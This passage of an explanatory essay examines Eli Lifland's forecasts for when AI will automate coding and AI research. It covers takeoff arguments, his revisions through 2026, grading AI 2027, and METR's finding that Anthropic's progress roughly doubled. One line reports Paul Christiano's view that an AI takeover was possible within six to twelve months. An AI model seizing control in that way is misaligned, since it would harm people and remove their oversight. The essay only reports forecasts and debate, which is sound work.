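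For example, suppose an automated coder is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028, 2032 or 2040, and TED-AI then takes half a year, 1.25 years or seven years, also with equal probability. The median date for the coder is 2032 and the median interval is 1.25 years, but the median of the nine possible arrival dates for TED-AI is in 2035. Many of the later dates come from one long delay in either stage, with no equally large saving to offset it.

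The example treats the two stages as independent, but Lifland expects short waits to go with short takeoffs, which reduces the effect. If the shortest wait always came with the shortest takeoff, the next shortest with the next shortest, and so on, the median date for TED-AI would be early 2033. So his three-year gap requires very long tails or a fairly weak correlation between the lengths of the two stages.

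### Why early automation suggests a fast takeoff

Lifland connects when coding is automated to how fast progress goes afterward because both depend on how much capability AI companies get from a given amount of computing power and research. If full coding automation arrives within a year, it must have needed relatively little of either, so the remaining steps to superintelligence would probably need less too.

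The AI Futures Model shows the same pattern. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than the 2025 takeoff model did with its median parameters. This pattern is partly built into the model, because the modellers specified that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste.

Kokotajlo doubted the connection in the same post. If coding automation comes late, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, and the first systems to manage it may use that power very inefficiently. That would leave a lot of room for quick improvement, so a late takeoff could be extremely fast. Lifland's argument seems stronger for the next few years, before computing power has had decades to accumulate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. If Lifland's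 argument is right, that forecast is also a reason to expect a faster takeoff than the one he described on AXRP.

### The case for a slower takeoff

Some critics cite Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. An AI that wrote no code could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments.

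The reply works against a fixed limit on speed, but only if research taste can improve far beyond that of the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than people do. They point out that the best researchers are well ahead of the median and show no sign of being close to a ceiling. That makes some further improvement likely, but it is little help in judging whether the improvement could be tenfold or a thousandfold. They call their reasoning about the upper limit highly speculative.

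Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, make a stronger objection. Their argument, as Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise it, concerns *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total research done doubles. In Lifland's newer terms, *r* is roughly M divided by beta. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same threshold, and in its model progress slows again as software nears its limits.

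Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiment compute and data. Even if r started above 1, they expect it would soon fall, ending the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also considers the possibility that finding better algorithms requires fast-growing computing power. If it does, progress at a company with a fixed supply of chips could slow down even with excellent researchers.

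Kokotajlo and Lifland answered in 2025 that r was much higher, about 4 by one of their calculations. The economic modeller Tom Davidson had put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses a lot, because new algorithms can also do things the old ones could not do with any amount of computing power. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best engines. Davidson doubles r to allow for new abilities, which they consider too little. The chess comparison is a good reason to adjust r upwards, but it does not show by how much.

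Lifland's newer estimates weaken that answer. If each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the last, M is only about 0.8 times beta, so r is about 0.8. This puts his December 2025 median on Erdil and Barnett's side of the threshold, at least when progress comes only from better taste, with no new chips. He still expects superintelligence about two years after an automated coder because he is very uncertain about M and beta and expects growing computing power and automated industry to help. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids this dispute by treating coding and taste as one skill, so METR does not use it to forecast takeoff.

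## How does he change his forecast when new evidence arrives?

Lifland's largest change of mind since AI 2027 came out was in November 2026, when he forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. His medians had moved later during 2025, then earlier by about a year and a half in April 2026. All the figures in the table are his own except the last AGI entry, which is a range across the AI Futures Project's forecasters.

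| Date of forecast | Coding or research milestone | AGI (TED-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | none given | mid-2030s |
| April 2025 | superhuman coder: 2030 | about 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | automated coder: 2032 | 2035 |
| 2 April 2026 | automated coder: mid-2030 | about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| 16 August 2026 | slightly earlier than in April | slightly earlier than in April |
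| 10 November 2026 | SAR: probably 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

He became more cautious in 2025 than the move from 2030 to 2032 suggests, because the later date is for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone than the earlier forecast's superhuman coder. On AXRP he also gave a median of 2036 for superintelligence, roughly a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and a 75% chance of one by the late 2030s or 2040. By November he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive by the end of 2027.

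News reports have sometimes credited Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Model's front page originally showed results with Lifland's parameters because he was its first author, and journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's even though a label beside the graphs named Lifland. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved from 2028 to about 2030, but a reader who mistook Lifland's figure for his would have thought it had moved to 2035. The page now shows Kokotajlo's forecast.

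### What he counts as evidence

Lifland is looking for a trend that people with different views would extend in roughly the same way, but he is less sure how closely a model should have to fit the past. Some people argue that horizons have doubled faster in recent years, and that this is evidence of superexponential growth. Lifland thinks it would be a bit like cheating for him to use that argument, since he would expect growth to become superexponential eventually whatever the recent data showed. He still gives the fit some weight, because a model that matches the data is better than one that doesn't. So a new AI model's test results can easily change his estimate of how fast horizons are growing now, but have much less effect on how much he expects the doublings to speed up later.

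By the time of the interview, Lifland was worried about running out of measurements. Filan said that METR's tasks were close to saturated, meaning that the best AI systems could do nearly all of them. Such a test gives little information about how much longer a task would have to be before the AI failed. Lifland had hoped to rely more on uplift instead, but METR had recently explained that it could no longer measure uplift properly, because that requires comparing people working with and without AI, and developers no longer wanted to work without it. Other researchers were giving up on new benchmarks because writing difficult enough tasks was so hard. Lifland found this frustrating, since a forecaster ought to have clearer trends to work with as AGI gets closer.

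He mentioned one promising alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It draws on far more data than time horizons do, and he thought it could stand in for effective compute in a model like his.

### Grading AI 2027

Lifland also updates by comparing the scenario with what has happened since. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated how fast each measured quantity had moved relative to the scenario, and found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team then adjusted the scenario's remaining dates to that pace. AI 2027 has coding automated around the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected computing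 power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland's own median for full coding automation was still in the early 2030s, so he treated the exercise as one input among several.

The 65% is an average of very different results. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical AI 2027-speed run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph the team had circulated.

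The 17% score for uplift is misleading. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI 2027 team then lowered its estimate of the starting level of uplift. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone replying for the project said the low score came mostly from this correction rather than from slow growth in uplift.

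The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. All of these figures support dates somewhat later than the scenario's, but none is precise enough to distinguish 2028 from 2029.

### April and August 2026

In April, Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 after new test results. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the trend was faster on METR's revised task suite, and that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the rapid growth seen since 2024. Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4.5, which means they grow about 6.3-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

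One month matters so much because it applies to every remaining doubling. If the 80% horizon was about three hours, it had to double about 13 times to reach the ten working years that Lifland required in 2025. Shortening each doubling by a month would bring the date forward by roughly 13 months, and by more if the later doublings would have fallen in years when investment was slowing.

The team also considered evidence other than benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies were also still predicting automated AI research sooner than the team did. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed. They reasoned that if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt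 one would arrive by then, so the predictions of those who do expect one must count slightly in favour.

The August update changed the method more than the dates. Lifland and his co-authors wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift. They preferred the uplift method, which extends the trend in uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI is no help. For example, if coding uplift has risen from 1.5x to 2x, the extra speed has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and two more doublings would take uplift to 3x and then 5x. The trend is extended until uplift reaches the level expected of an automated coder.

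The new methods gave slightly earlier dates, and the team felt somewhat more confident. But the uplift method depends on how much AI speeds up developers, which Lifland had said was becoming impossible to measure. Without controlled trials, the main evidence is what developers say about their own speed, and METR's trial had shown how unreliable such reports can be. A reader of the February grading noted that the speed-ups reported for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and the AI Futures Project replied that it also wished for better estimates.

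### METR's study of Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR published the evidence that changed Lifland's forecast most. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

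Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public calculation. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR said may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

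Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such evidence does not fit well with Lifland's wish for a trend that people of different views could agree on. People who read the report came away with very different dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

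### Where the 1.7x comes from

Lifland and colleagues took METR's two estimates to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure can be reached in two ways. A 1.9x speedup adds 0.9 to the original speed, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives 1.7x. Alternatively, rounding the speedup to 2x and using 80% as an exponent gives 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7.

This is much more than making Anthropic's staff 1.7 times as productive. Part of AI progress comes from training on more chips, and more productive staff do little to speed that up in the short run. Suppose, for illustration, that half of normal progress comes from more training compute and half from better software. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast for total progress to reach 1.7x (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). If software progress also rises only with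 the square root of staff productivity, because computing power limits experiments, then staff would have to be nearly six times as productive.

The same illustration helps explain why Lifland and colleagues put this five months ahead of AI 2027. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which would make overall progress only about 1.45 times as fast.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November. The AI Futures Project said a main reason for the later dates in its December 2025 model was that it predicted less help from AI before coding was fully automated. So the evidence contradicted the model on a point where the team had become more cautious. This doesn't show that the earlier 2025 model was right, since it had exaggerated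 the effect through a mistake about diminishing returns. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the newer model but reached no strong conclusions.

### How far do the extrapolations agree?

The team then estimated the date of a SAR in six ways.

| Method | SAR date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from AI |
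| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift | mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate; leaves out further speed-up |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | during 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
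| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 | Relies on runs the model considered unlikely |

These dates all fall within about a year and a half of one another, and the middle of the range is in the second half of 2027. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be, because several of the methods use the same recent data from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration in that data, the dates from the straight-line estimate and the filtered model will both be too early.

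The team built the filtered model by running its existing simulations and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. If the match was unlikely because the model is wrong, the remaining runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. The result also depends on which data the runs have to match. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x over six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7x.

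All the authors concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They called for an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development.

### Did they update too far?

The low end of METR's range would have been much less surprising. If Anthropic were progressing 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24x. The all-developer figure of 1.4x would give about 1.3x. Both are within the 1.15x to 1.3x that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

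Mowshowitz thinks the opposite mistake, underweighting what was already public, was more common. Six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5x, and staff at the companies had long been warning that progress was accelerating. In his view, anyone who made a large update because of METR's report had given this evidence too little weight. This is a fair criticism of the August forecast insofar as the team gave company insiders little weight, but the team couldn't have used the Opus 5.5 estimate, which came out after that forecast.

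Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but thought that people had gone too far in applying them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster AI research tells us little about the step from a SAR to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI could automate AI research. They expect it to get stuck afterwards, for example because it needs data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's study gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection has most force against the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and leaves the SAR forecast alone. (Tadepalli treats TED-AI as superintelligence, which Lifland's group counts as a later milestone.)

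His other objection does affect the SAR forecast. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli suspects that more computing power for *experiments* was an important cause. If so, AI would account for less than 80% of the acceleration, and the feedback loop would be weaker than 1.7x implies. Outsiders can't easily judge how much weaker, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

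Tom Davidson, whose simple model the team had used, separated the two questions in much the same way. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

### The new time horizons

Ten days after the November forecast, METR released the longer tasks Lifland had been hoping for. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR's original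 plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months, slightly faster than the 4.5 months Lifland had used since April.

The results on judgement were much less favourable to a SAR in 2027. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation takes research taste, which a SAR needs but an automated coder does not. Evaluation design is only one kind of research task, but for Lifland's forecast to come true, models would have to go from producing no useful designs to matching the best researchers in about 13 months.
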